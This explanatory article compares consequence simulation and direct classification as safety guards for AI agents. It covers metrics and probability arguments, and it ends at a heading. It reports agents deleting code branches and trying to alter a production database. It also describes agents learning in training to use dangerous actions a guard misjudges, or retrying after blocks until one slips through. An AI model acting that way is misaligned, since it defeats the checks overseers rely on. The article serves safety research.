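# Consequence simulation and direct risk classification by language models

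## The two methods and how they work

A language model can estimate the risk of a proposed action in two main ways. In *direct classification*, the model reads the situation and the action and immediately gives a risk label or score. In *consequence simulation*, the model first writes down what the action would lead to, then uses that prediction to judge the risk. Developers use both methods mainly as safety checks on AI agents. Most studies comparing them date from 2026.

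### Agents, tool calls and guards

An *agent* is a language model that acts in an environment by running commands, calling software tools or operating a screen. A *tool call* is one proposed action with its arguments, such as deleting a named file or paying a sum to a named account. After each call, the environment returns an observation, such as an error message or a new web page, and the agent picks its next call. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, write such a run as a sequence $(a_1, \omega_1, \dots, a_N, \omega_N)$, where each $a$ is an action and each $\omega$ is the observation that follows it. The agent learns about the environment only through these observations, and most of the state of the machine or website remains hidden from it, including much of what a command may affect.

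A *guard* is a model or system that checks a proposed tool call before it runs. It can allow the call, block it, or send it back with a reason so that the agent proposes something else. In August 2026, Anthropic made a guard called auto mode the default in its programming agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the guard is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. Control returns to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Developers can also use danger estimates in training, by lowering the agent's reward for each action scored as dangerous.

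All of these uses need an estimate before any failure happens, because many failures cannot be undone. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another that tried to alter a production database.

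Serious accidents are also rare, so past logs contain few examples to learn from. Anthropic could assemble only 52 real cases of its agent overstepping what users had authorized, because each one required the agent to try something dangerous in a real session and someone to catch and label it. That is too few to estimate the failure rate of a particular command.

A person could approve each call instead, but people pay less attention as the prompts repeat. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because the set-up was artificial and the code wasn't their own.

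### One action, judged both ways

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guard for agents that operate computers, describes a case that clearly shows how the two methods differ. A user asks an agent to get a Python project running. The project needs a different version of Python from the one on the machine, and its instructions do not mention a virtual environment, which would keep the new version separate from the rest of the system. The agent therefore proposes to change the system's Python.

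A direct classifier receives the user's request, the recent steps, the current state of the machine, any safety rules, and the proposed command. It returns a label such as "safe" or a score such as 0.1. The command here looks like a routine upgrade because it comes from an ordinary source, it fixes the immediate problem, and the user asked for a working project. A classifier that relies on these features will rate it as safe.

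Consequence simulation starts from the same input, but the model first writes a prediction of what will happen. For this command, it might predict that the project will now run, but that the package manager and several system services will stop working because they depend on the old version, and that repair may require reinstalling the operating system. A judging step then takes the prediction and the original input and returns a label or score. Because the prediction describes a broken machine, the label is likely to be "risky".

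Write $x$ for the context, $a$ for the proposed action and $r$ for the risk estimate. Direct classification is a single mapping,

$$r = C(x, a),$$

and consequence simulation is a chain of two,

$$\hat{o} = W(x, a), \qquad r = J(x, a, \hat{o}),$$

where $W$ is the *world model*, the model that predicts how the environment changes, $\hat{o}$ is the predicted outcome and $J$ is the judging step. One language model often fills both roles. The predicted outcome $\hat{o}$ is text that the model has generated and not a fresh observation of the machine, so it is not obvious that it should improve the estimate at all.

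The example illustrates what simulation is for, but it does not show that simulation works better. Chen and colleagues observed the upgrade, but they say only that a guard without prediction would likely have allowed it. A direct classifier that has learned how often system Python upgrades go wrong could flag the command without writing anything about services. A world model could just as well predict that the new version installs cleanly and the project runs, and this reassuring text would make the danger harder to spot in the judging step than it would be with no prediction.

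### Variants of each method

The simplest form of direct classification gives only a label. Auto mode starts with this form, using a model that outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, for each call that simpler rules have not already cleared. If the token is yes, the model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding, and it then produces a label with a rationale.

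Anthropic also gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's own prose and the tools' outputs. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in web pages. The choice of what a guard reads is separate from the choice between classifying and simulating.

The two methods can overlap when a classifier writes a rationale. Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate a command's real-world impact, not its surface wording, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must work out what the script does. A rationale written under such instructions may well contain a sentence or two of prediction. Strictly defined, direct classification means the model reaches its label without writing a predicted outcome, so anyone comparing the methods fairly has to check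 whether the direct classifier wrote predictions in its rationales.

Consequence simulation can run inside a single prompt, as it does in SafePred. In one call, the model predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the task in the longer run, then compares that prediction with a list of safety rules, and writes advice for the agent if it finds a violation. The output contains the predicted changes, the expected long-term impact, the rules violated, an explanation and a risk score. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the action does not run, and the agent uses the advice to revise its choice and, if necessary, its plan.

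One sample output that Chen and colleagues print shows that the predicted screen may contribute little to the risk score. A user had asked an agent to indent some lines of code, but text planted on the screen told it to stop, and the agent proposed to give up. The model predicted no visible change to the screen but still gave a risk score of 0.8, because its long-range forecast was that giving up would end the task and because obeying planted text broke a rule.

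Other guards split prediction and judgement into separate calls. In *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), one call writes three to six sentences on what the agent will probably do next, in the neutral style of an audit log. This forecast must not contain evaluative words such as "harmful", because all judgement is left to a later call. The later call receives the user's instruction, the steps so far and the forecast, along with a warning that the forecast may be vague or wrong. It returns a few sentences of reasoning and one of three labels: safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the "unsafe" label stops the agent. Separate calls let researchers replace or remove the forecast and see whether the verdict changes, which is much harder when the forecast and verdict are part of one continuous text.

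Predictions also differ in *horizon*, the number of actions ahead that they reach, where horizon 1 is the action under review. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing prohibited personal data, and then acknowledges the result. In the paper's scoring, each label applies only to the action at that horizon, so the correct label is "risky" at horizon 3, when the agent publishes the data, and "safe" again at horizon 4.

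A model can forecast horizon 3 in a single prediction, or it can predict each step in turn and use each prediction as input for the next. Zhao and colleagues call the first approach "direct" prediction, a term that describes how a world model forecasts a later risk and should not be confused with direct classification. Step-by-step prediction gives the judging step more detail, but an early mistake carries over into everything after it. Chen and colleagues avoid it for that reason and instead have their model write one general statement about long-term impact.

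### Predicting the environment and predicting the agent

A guard that simulates the consequences of an action can predict how the environment will respond or what the agent will do next. For example, it might predict that the package manager will fail after an upgrade, or that the agent will see the failure and start deleting packages to clear the error. Published guards differ in which of these they predict, and results for one kind cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

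SafePred mostly predicts the environment, but also judges the progress of the task. The forecasting call in JANUS predicts what the agent will do and the immediate results of its likely actions. Predicting the environment requires knowledge of software, websites and institutions, and anyone with a copy of the system can check a prediction by running the command. To predict the agent, a forecaster needs to know how a particular model behaves under a particular instruction, and the correct prediction can change when a developer replaces that model.

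The choice of method also changes what is judged. In JANUS, the judging step assesses whether the agent's whole run, including past steps and the forecast, will materially advance something harmful. A guard of this kind can block a harmless file read because it predicts a leak three steps later. That may be the last convenient moment to intervene, or the interruption may be unnecessary because a later check would have caught the leak.

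### Running the action in a sandbox

In *sandbox execution*, the guard restores a copy of the environment, runs the proposed action there and observes the result instead of predicting it. Zhao and colleagues built this as a comparison condition. In their version, the copy starts from the current state, the live system stays untouched until the guard approves, and the guard checks the observed result against the safety rules. For the Python upgrade, a guard would clone the machine, change the version and try the package manager.

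An observed failure is much better evidence than a predicted one, but a sandbox run can reveal only failures that occur during the step that ran and that someone thought to check for. A service that breaks at the next restart will look healthy in a sandbox that never restarts. Many environments are also hard to copy. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that on a live website an agent cannot reset the system to undo an order or a change of privacy settings, and no one can clone a bank or the recipient of an email. Prediction is the only way to assess the outcomes of such actions in advance.

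"Sandbox" has another common meaning. Programming tools such as Claude Code offer a sandbox where the agent does all its real work, cut off from the network and most of the machine. This kind of sandbox limits damage but doesn't estimate risk.

### How studies score a guard

Most studies treat risk as the thing to detect and count four kinds of case: risky actions the guard flags, risky actions it misses, safe actions it flags, and safe actions it passes. *Recall* is the share of risky actions the guard flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are risky. The *false alarm rate*, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of safe actions the guard flags. *Accuracy* is the share of all actions the guard classifies correctly.

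The invented counts below show three guards on the same 1,000 actions, of which 20 are risky.

| Guard | Risky, flagged | Risky, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 98.0% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Lenient | 5 | 15 | 10 | 970 | 97.5% | 25% | 33% | 1.0% |
| Strict | 18 | 2 | 60 | 920 | 93.8% | 90% | 23% | 6.1% |

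Ranking these guards by accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order for preventing accidents. The guard that does nothing scores highest because 98% of the actions were safe. Zhao and colleagues report recall separately because a predictor can miss a large share of the dangerous cases and still have high accuracy when most cases are safe.

Precision, the share of blocks that are justified, also falls when dangerous calls are rare, even for a good guard. On its test sets, the full version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of dangerous ones (a recall of 83%). If one call in a thousand were dangerous, then among a million calls the guard would correctly block about 830 and wrongly block about 4,000, so only about one block in six would be justified. If one call in a hundred were dangerous, about two blocks in three would be justified. Test sets with equal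 numbers of safe and risky cases therefore overstate how often a guard's warnings will be right in use.

The recall figure is rough because it is based on the 52 real cases, about nine of which were missed. A standard confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 30%.

*Attack success rate* is the share of whole test episodes in which the harmful result occurs despite the guard, so lower is better. An episode may contain dozens of tool calls, and a guard that allows several suspicious ones but blocks the decisive one still prevents the harm. The rate also depends on the agent, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction lowers it without the guard's help. The name can mislead, since Xiong and colleagues also use it for LPS-Bench, a test of long-range planning that includes scenarios with no attacker. A guard that blocked every action would score zero, so the rate means little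 without a measure of how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Where the methods came from

Agent safety research first used language models to simulate an agent's environment for testing. In 2023 Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 made up plausible responses when an agent called a tool, such as a bank or a door lock. Another model then read the whole run and scored its safety. The test cases used harmless but incomplete instructions, and an adversarial version of the emulator set up situations in which a careless assumption would do damage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu had 311 tools and 144 test cases, and that an evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in real sandboxes. Human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found as real risks. The review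 calls the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate, but by the definitions above it is one minus precision. ToolEmu judged finished runs and did not guard live ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, still recommends testing agents with emulated tools before giving them access to real ones.

The practice of predicting an action's result before taking it came from 2024 work on web agents, which aimed to complete tasks rather than prevent harm. Chae and colleagues built WMA, a web agent that proposes several actions, predicts in words how each would change the page, and takes the one whose predicted result scores best. Before building it, they found that the models of that year averaged only 55%, barely better than chance, at picking the true next page over a similar false one. But GPT-4o chose the right action 73% of the time when it was given the real outcomes of ten candidate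 actions, compared with 53% without them.

WebDreamer, by Gu and colleagues, added a module that predicts the agent's next action, so that it could simulate several steps ahead. With GPT-4o, it raised task success on VisualWebArena, a set of mock websites, from 17.6% to 23.6%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the simulation and had the model rate the candidate actions directly. Simulating two or three steps ahead did worse than simulating one, mainly because the simulated agent took actions that were not available on the simulated page.

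The guards of 2026 kept this design but scored danger instead of progress. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes both WebDreamer and SafeMCP, one of these guards, as adaptations of an older idea, planning with a world model. It objects that look-ahead by a language model can take a lot of computation when a guard must repeat it for every action.

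## When a predicted outcome can improve the estimate

Simulating consequences is worth the computation only if the predicted outcome makes the risk estimate more accurate. Probability theory gives some reasons to doubt that it will, but also identifies conditions under which it can.

### The estimate as a sum over outcomes

Suppose that an action $a$ in context $x$ will have exactly one of several possible outcomes $o$. By the law of total probability, the chance of harm is

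$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, a) = \sum_o P(o \mid x, a)\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, a, o).$$

The total probability of harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by the chance of harm if it occurs. In consequence simulation, the world model estimates the first factor and the judging step estimates the second. Direct classification estimates the total probability of harm in one step.

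In the Python upgrade example, using invented numbers, the upgrade goes cleanly with probability 0.70, breaks a few of the user's packages with probability 0.20, and breaks the package manager with probability 0.10. The chances of serious harm in these cases are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.95, respectively. Multiplying each chance of harm by the probability of its case and adding the results gives 0.007 + 0.040 + 0.095, or about 14%. A perfectly coherent model, whose probabilities always obey this rule, would also answer 14% if asked directly. Simulation could not change its estimate, even if that estimate was wrong.

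*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured how close seven current models come to this ideal. In one kind of item, the model received an inspection log for a pump with three possible faults. In separate calls, it estimated the chance that the pump would fail within 30 days, the chance of each fault, and the chance of failure given each fault. Potash then compared the direct estimate of failure with the probability implied by the other estimates. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

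Of the two answers, the sum was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Where the answers were far apart, the sum was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku, so a developer would have to find out which answer to trust for each model. A large gap was still a useful warning, because answers with one had roughly two to five times the error of consistent answers. The unknowns in this test were existing facts, such as which fault a pump has, and not the results of actions. Potash also kept only items in which the true probability of the target event was between 10% and 90%, so the test provides little evidence about rare harms.

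### More computation but no new information

When one model does both jobs, the predicted outcome comes from the same weights and context as a direct label would. A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what such text can add. If $o$ is the real outcome and $\hat{o}$ is a prediction computed from the context and action, then

$$I(\hat{o}; o) \le I(x, a; o),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A forecast that the package manager will break is therefore no extra evidence that it will. The request, the command and the model's training already contained whatever support the forecast has.

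The inequality does not account for the work needed to extract that information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) shows that a calculation can increase information, as measured for an observer with limited computing time. A language model has such a limit because it can do only a fixed amount of computation if it must give a label immediately. Each word it writes before the label allows more computation.

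A separately trained world model can add information, because its weights may hold facts that the judging model lacks. *How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared world models with and without training on the environment in five text environments, including household tasks and a mock online shop. The agent chose among five proposed actions by rating their predicted results, as the web agent WMA does. For the strongest agent, Gemma-4-31B, predictions from a model with no training on the environment lowered the reward in four of the five environments. In the shop, they lowered it from 0.90 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is the reward with perfect predictions, while a world model fine-tuned on recorded actions and results raised it to 0.94. Weaker agents usually gained even from the model without this training. These scores measure task success, not danger, but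 they show that predictions can make a capable agent perform worse.

### Why an intermediate step can help

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the value of intermediate steps to the way training data clusters. Few texts about France describe the climate of its capital. Many say that the capital is Paris, and many others describe the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two relationships it has learned well in place of one it has barely encountered. In symbols, if $B$ carries all the influence of $A$ on $C$, then

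$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A).$$

They prove a version of this for a chain of variables, each of which depends only on the one before. The learner is trained only on neighbouring pairs, with an objective that also favours giving every value the same probability. For two variables that never appear together, no data offset that preference, so the direct estimate is an even guess. For neighbours, the learner's estimate is a blend of the truth and the even guess, and chaining these blends preserves part of the truth. For example, suppose the true probability of a "yes" is 90% and the chained estimate gives the truth a weight of 0.6. Direct estimation returns 50%, while the chain returns 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

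The researchers then trained small language models on samples from artificial networks of 100 variables, making sure that certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. When each sample covered a cluster of variables that influenced one another, generating intermediate variables gave much better estimates for the missing pairs than direct estimates did. It gave no substantial advantage when the samples contained nearly all the variables, and irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. For pairs that did appear together in the clustered samples, the direct estimate was already almost perfect. These results average over ten sampled chains. With only a few chains, the error was high because each chain might take an unrepresentative path.

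The experiments did not involve agents, but they suggest where simulation should help a guard. Some documents explain which system tools depend on the installed Python, and others explain how to recover from a broken package manager. Few connect an ordinary request to run a project with reinstalling the operating system. A written prediction can link the two. By contrast, many pages warn against the command that deletes a machine's root directory, so a classifier can judge that command directly, without a prediction. Real reasoning data seems to have the same clustered structure. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) reports that single reasoning steps had a similarity of 0.935 to the training data, compared with 0.760 for whole solutions.

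The benefit of writing out steps also depends on whether they follow the same rule. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses a simplified reasoner that learns from worked examples. If all $T$ steps follow the same rule, as in repeated addition, each example shows that rule $T$ times, so the reasoner needs roughly $1/T$ as many examples. This saving is not guaranteed when the steps follow different rules. That seems to be true of consequence simulation, because predicting what software will do and judging whether the result is acceptable are different skills. Writing the steps can still help there if each step is much more clear-cut than going straight from the action to the verdict.

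Even a measured improvement would not prove that the model based its estimate on the events it predicted. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) explains that written steps may help through their content or by giving the model more computation. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found that reasoning text with its words shuffled still produced better answers than no reasoning text, and that much of the benefit came from short runs of neighbouring words. A forecast might therefore help a guard model by placing "package manager" next to "broken", even if it describes the failure incorrectly.

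### The break-even point for recall

Whether simulation catches more risky actions depends on how often the prediction shows the danger and how the judging step responds. Among truly risky actions, let $q$ be the chance that the prediction shows a real harm. Let $s$ be the share that the judging step flags when the prediction shows the harm, and $f$ the share that it flags when the prediction does not. Then

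$$\text{recall of simulation} = qs + (1 - q)f.$$

If direct classification has recall $d$, and $s$ is larger than $f$, simulation wins on recall only when

$$q > \frac{d - f}{s - f}.$$

With the invented values $s = 0.95$, $f = 0.10$ and $d = 0.60$, the threshold is 0.50/0.85, or about 0.59. A world model that predicts the real harm in half of the risky cases would lower recall from 60% to 52.5%, while one that predicts it in 80% would raise recall to 78%.

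The table gives the required $q$ for other invented values, with $s$ fixed at 0.95.

| Recall of direct classification ($d$) | Required $q$ if $f = 0.10$ | Required $q$ if $f = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A better direct classifier is harder to improve on with simulation. If $d$ exceeds $s$, even a perfect world model won't make simulation better than direct classification, because the judging step misses too many of the harms described in the predicted outcomes.

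The value of $f$ matters most when the direct classifier is mediocre. If the judging step accepts a reassuring forecast, $f$ will be low, even if that step would have flagged the action without the forecast. An instruction to treat the forecast as possibly wrong, such as the one in JANUS, should raise $f$. But $f$ can also be low because the cases are hard. If a model hasn't learned that system tools depend on Python, it will probably omit the breakage from its forecast and also miss the danger when it classifies directly. Simulation then finds harm mainly in cases that direct classification would have caught anyway. To measure the benefit, researchers have to run both methods on the same actions and count the cases that only one catches.

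### Invented harms and false alarms

World models also predict harms that would never happen. Among safe actions, let $v$ be the chance that the prediction invents a harm, and let $g$ be the share that the judging step flags when the prediction shows none. If the judging step reacts to invented harms as it does to real ones, the false alarm rate is $vs + (1 - v)g$. Simulation beats a direct classifier with false alarm rate $e$ only when

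$$v < \frac{e - g}{s - g}.$$

With invented values of $e = 0.03$, $g = 0.01$ and $s = 0.95$, the limit is about 0.021, so the world model can wrongly predict harm for only about one in 47 safe actions. This requirement is much stricter than the one on recall.

The next table, also an illustration, applies the two formulas to 100,000 actions, of which 100 are risky. It uses the values above, with $q = 0.80$ and $v = 0.05$.

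| Method | Risky actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classification | 60 | 2,997 | 2.0% |
| Consequence simulation | 78 | 5,694 | 1.4% |

Simulation catches 18 more risky actions but interrupts about 2,700 more safe ones, or about 150 extra interruptions for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile if the catch saves a production database and an interruption only makes the agent look for another route. It is not worthwhile if a person has to review each interruption, because that person will soon start approving everything.

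A model can also invent a harm and recommend a damaging precaution against it. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a strategy-game test of language models as advisers, one model recommended a tax increase to pay for defences against a threat that never appeared, and the agent lost research. Another adviser corrected the agent when it exaggerated a danger by treating a conditional probability of losing as a certainty. The correction led the agent to concentrate its remaining gold on one defender, which saved two cities.

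### Rare catastrophes

Suppose an action destroys data 2% of the time and is otherwise harmless. A world model that correctly predicts the most likely outcome will describe a harmless one, so the judging step will rate the action as harmless. A single prediction includes only the most probable outcome from the sum above and omits the one that contributes all the danger. A direct classifier that has learned the accident rate can return 0.02.

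Sampling several outcomes helps only slowly. If each sample is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples includes a disaster of probability $p$ is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a disaster has probability $p = 0.02$, ten samples have an 18% chance of including it at least once, and raising that chance to 95% takes 149 samples. If the probability is one in a thousand, reaching 95% takes 2,995 samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about estimating frequencies. When an event's probability is well below $1/n$, the average over $n$ samples is almost always zero, so a one-in-ten-billion risk looks the same as a far smaller one.

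Language models are also poor at independent sampling. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. It gave the first answer in all 200 calls. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each sample came from a separate call. On *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which covers 40 distributions, the best model scored about 33%. Ten calls to a world model may therefore all predict much the same benign outcome, and the 18% figure is optimistic.

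Asking once for a list of outcomes with their probabilities may work better. GPT-4o correctly described the 70/30 distribution when Jang and colleagues asked for it in a single call, but the prompt had already stated the numbers. Their test on public-opinion surveys is more informative. Asking for the distribution of answers in one call gave an error of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 for pooling answers from simulated respondents.

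Another remedy is to steer sampling towards the rare event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates rare language-model failures more efficiently by repeatedly moving samples towards partial texts that seem likely to end in such a failure. For a guard, however, a method of this kind would measure how often the world model generates text about a disaster, which could differ greatly from how often the disaster happens.

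A developer can also ask the model directly for the worst plausible outcome. This solves the problem of finding the disaster, but almost every action has a plausible one. An email can reach the wrong person, and a software package can contain malicious code. A guard that blocked every action that could plausibly cause serious harm would block nearly everything. The developer therefore also needs a probability for the worst outcome, so that the guard can weigh how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be.

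*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this weighting. It considers many theories $i$ of how the world works, one of which, $i^*$, is true. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true chance of harm is no greater than

$$\max_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\, P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\delta\, P(i^*)},$$

where $P(i^*)$ is the probability assigned to the true theory before any data arrived. Imagine one theory with probability 0.001 under which the action is certain to cause harm, and another with probability 0.5 under which harm has a 2% chance. The products are 0.001 and 0.01, so the more believable theory sets the bound. The denominator makes the result very cautious, though. If $\delta = 0.1$ and $P(i^*) = 0.2$, also invented, the bound is 50%, which would make many ordinary actions look unacceptable.

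### Errors over several steps

Many harms appear only after several actions, and a world model that predicts them step by step can make an error at any step. For example, if each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a six-step forecast is entirely right with probability $0.95^6$, or about 0.74.

Mistakes can also grow from one step to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the error after $h$ steps as roughly $\epsilon L^h/(L-1)$. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest one-step error, and $L$, assumed to be above 1, is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a small difference between two states. If $L = 2$, six steps can multiply the one-step error by about 64. In systems where differences shrink over time, errors can fade instead. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that the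 size of the errors depended most on the system's own behaviour. By analogy, a wrong guess about one of several unrelated files may do little damage to a forecast, while a wrong guess about the first stage of a database migration can make the rest of the forecast useless.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' accuracy fell quickly between predicting the next screen and planning a whole procedure. Other people's actions make forecasting harder still. In tests on the board game Diplomacy, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that predictions helped an agent choose its moves mainly when the predicting model was told what the other players would do. A longer forecast can reveal a delayed harm, but it also gives the model more chances to miss a real harm or predict a false one. Zhao and colleagues, who tested forecasts up to six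 actions ahead, found that giving predictions more influence over a guard did not steadily improve safety.

### Accurate predictions that don't serve the decision

The 0.74 figure counts every mistake equally, though some matter more to the decision than others. A forecast can get a file's timestamp wrong and still show that the file will be lost, or get everything on the screen right except the recipient of a payment. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions, call this problem *objective mismatch*, because the model is trained to predict accurately but the user needs good decisions.

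Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that accurate models can lead to bad decisions. Using a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, they adjusted only the last layer of a trained prediction model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller perform worse without making the predictions less accurate. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's score for predicting the next state improved slightly. Because this was a deliberate attack, it doesn't show how often accurate models lead to bad decisions. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), concludes that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

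In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) controlled which details their prediction models got wrong. An agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid that also contained irrelevant moving objects. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the errors were in irrelevant details and 37% of the time when most of them were in the positions and states its plan depended on. Changing the task changed which details mattered. Models trained on data were also systematically wrong about some rare events that decided the outcome.

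A guard has the same problem. A forecast of the Python upgrade could correctly give the new version number, the installer's messages and the successful start of the project, and omit only the broken package manager. It would score well on similarity to what happened and still lead to the wrong verdict. A clumsy forecast could score poorly but contain the one fact that matters. In *CivWorldBench*, one adviser had a higher forecasting score than two others but improved the agent's decisions less. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends testing whether a model predicts the effects that matter to the task and whether using it improves decisions.

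### Training an agent against the estimate

So far the guard has judged actions from an agent that was not trying to get past it. But an agent may learn to get past the guard if a developer penalises it during training for every action the guard scores as dangerous. Training reinforces actions that earn a high reward, and a dangerous shortcut whose predicted outcome looks harmless earns the same reward as a safe one.

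Suppose there are 100 dangerous ways to finish a task quickly and the guard recognizes 95 of them. If the agent picks among them at random, the guard's recall is 95%. Training penalizes the 95 it recognizes but not the other five. If the agent ends up using only those five, the guard's recall on the agent's dangerous actions falls to zero, although the guard hasn't changed and would still score 95% on the original test set. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training discourages only the actions the guard recognizes.

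Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, describe the same effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent may seek out the few states in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. In *WoVR* (2026), a world model predicts a successful grasp where the real robot fails. Further training changes the robot's behaviour, so the actions the model must predict differ even more from those it learned from. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports a similar mismatch when agents train in environments simulated by language models and reach situations that were absent from the simulator's own training.

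*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks any two policies, or ways of behaving, in the reverse of their true order. It proves that when an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The theorem does not show that the misranking is large or that training will find it.

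The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large misrankings become possible. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$, no misranking exceeds $\varepsilon$ as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

$$\frac{(1 + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ means tolerating misrankings worth up to one step's maximum reward. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for $\delta = 0.01$ and about 5.5 steps for $\delta = 0.05$. But because $\delta$ is the worst error over all situations and actions, not the average, a serious error in a single case brings it close to 1 and shortens the safe horizon to about two steps.

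Direct classifiers are vulnerable too, because an agent can learn which dangerous actions receive safe labels. With simulation, the agent can learn to exploit two components, the world model and the judging step. But simulation also produces a written prediction that developers can compare with what happened after the action ran. *WoVR* keeps correcting its world model in this way as the robot's behaviour changes. Developers can make this comparison for a guard only if the action runs somewhere safe and someone can observe any harm.

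A milder version of the same selection happens without any training. An agent that keeps trying alternatives after the guard blocks an action may eventually reach a dangerous one that the guard misjudges as safe. Auto mode limits this search by returning control to a person after three blocks in a row.

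## What direct classification achieves on its own

Consequence simulation helps less where direct classification already works well, and how well direct classification works depends heavily on training. In one study of web actions, a small model identified about a fifth of high-risk actions before training on the task and about three quarters afterwards.

### How developers build direct classifiers

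The quickest way to build a direct classifier is to prompt a general language model with the context, the proposed action and a definition of each label. Some models are trained specifically to apply rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a developer's written policy along with each case, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the model. It is one of the guards that Chen and colleagues compare with SafePred.

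Developers can also fine-tune a model on labelled examples. Most guards of this kind, such as Meta's Llama Guard, write their verdict as text. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, instead trained a small encoder, a model that reads the whole input at once and outputs a score for each label rather than text. On public tests of harmful text, the encoder's average F1 was 82.9, while a guard with three times as many parameters, which wrote out its reasoning first, scored 82.05. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and it is high only if both are high.

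*StepGuard* (2026) reports that guards trained on harmful text often perform poorly on agent actions, especially when the verdict depends on how the agent is using its tools over several steps. A harmful command, such as one that deletes the wrong folder, may contain no offensive language. The paper's own guard, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to classify single steps, averaged 84.8% accuracy and an F1 of 84.1 on tests of such steps. Training on whole runs does not necessarily improve classification of single steps. Another guard, AgentDoG, did better than its base model on whole runs but worse on single steps. The guard in *ToolSafe* (2026), trained to check each tool call before it runs, did substantially better than AGrail, a checklist-based system, and took about an eighth of the time.

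### Reading a score from label probabilities

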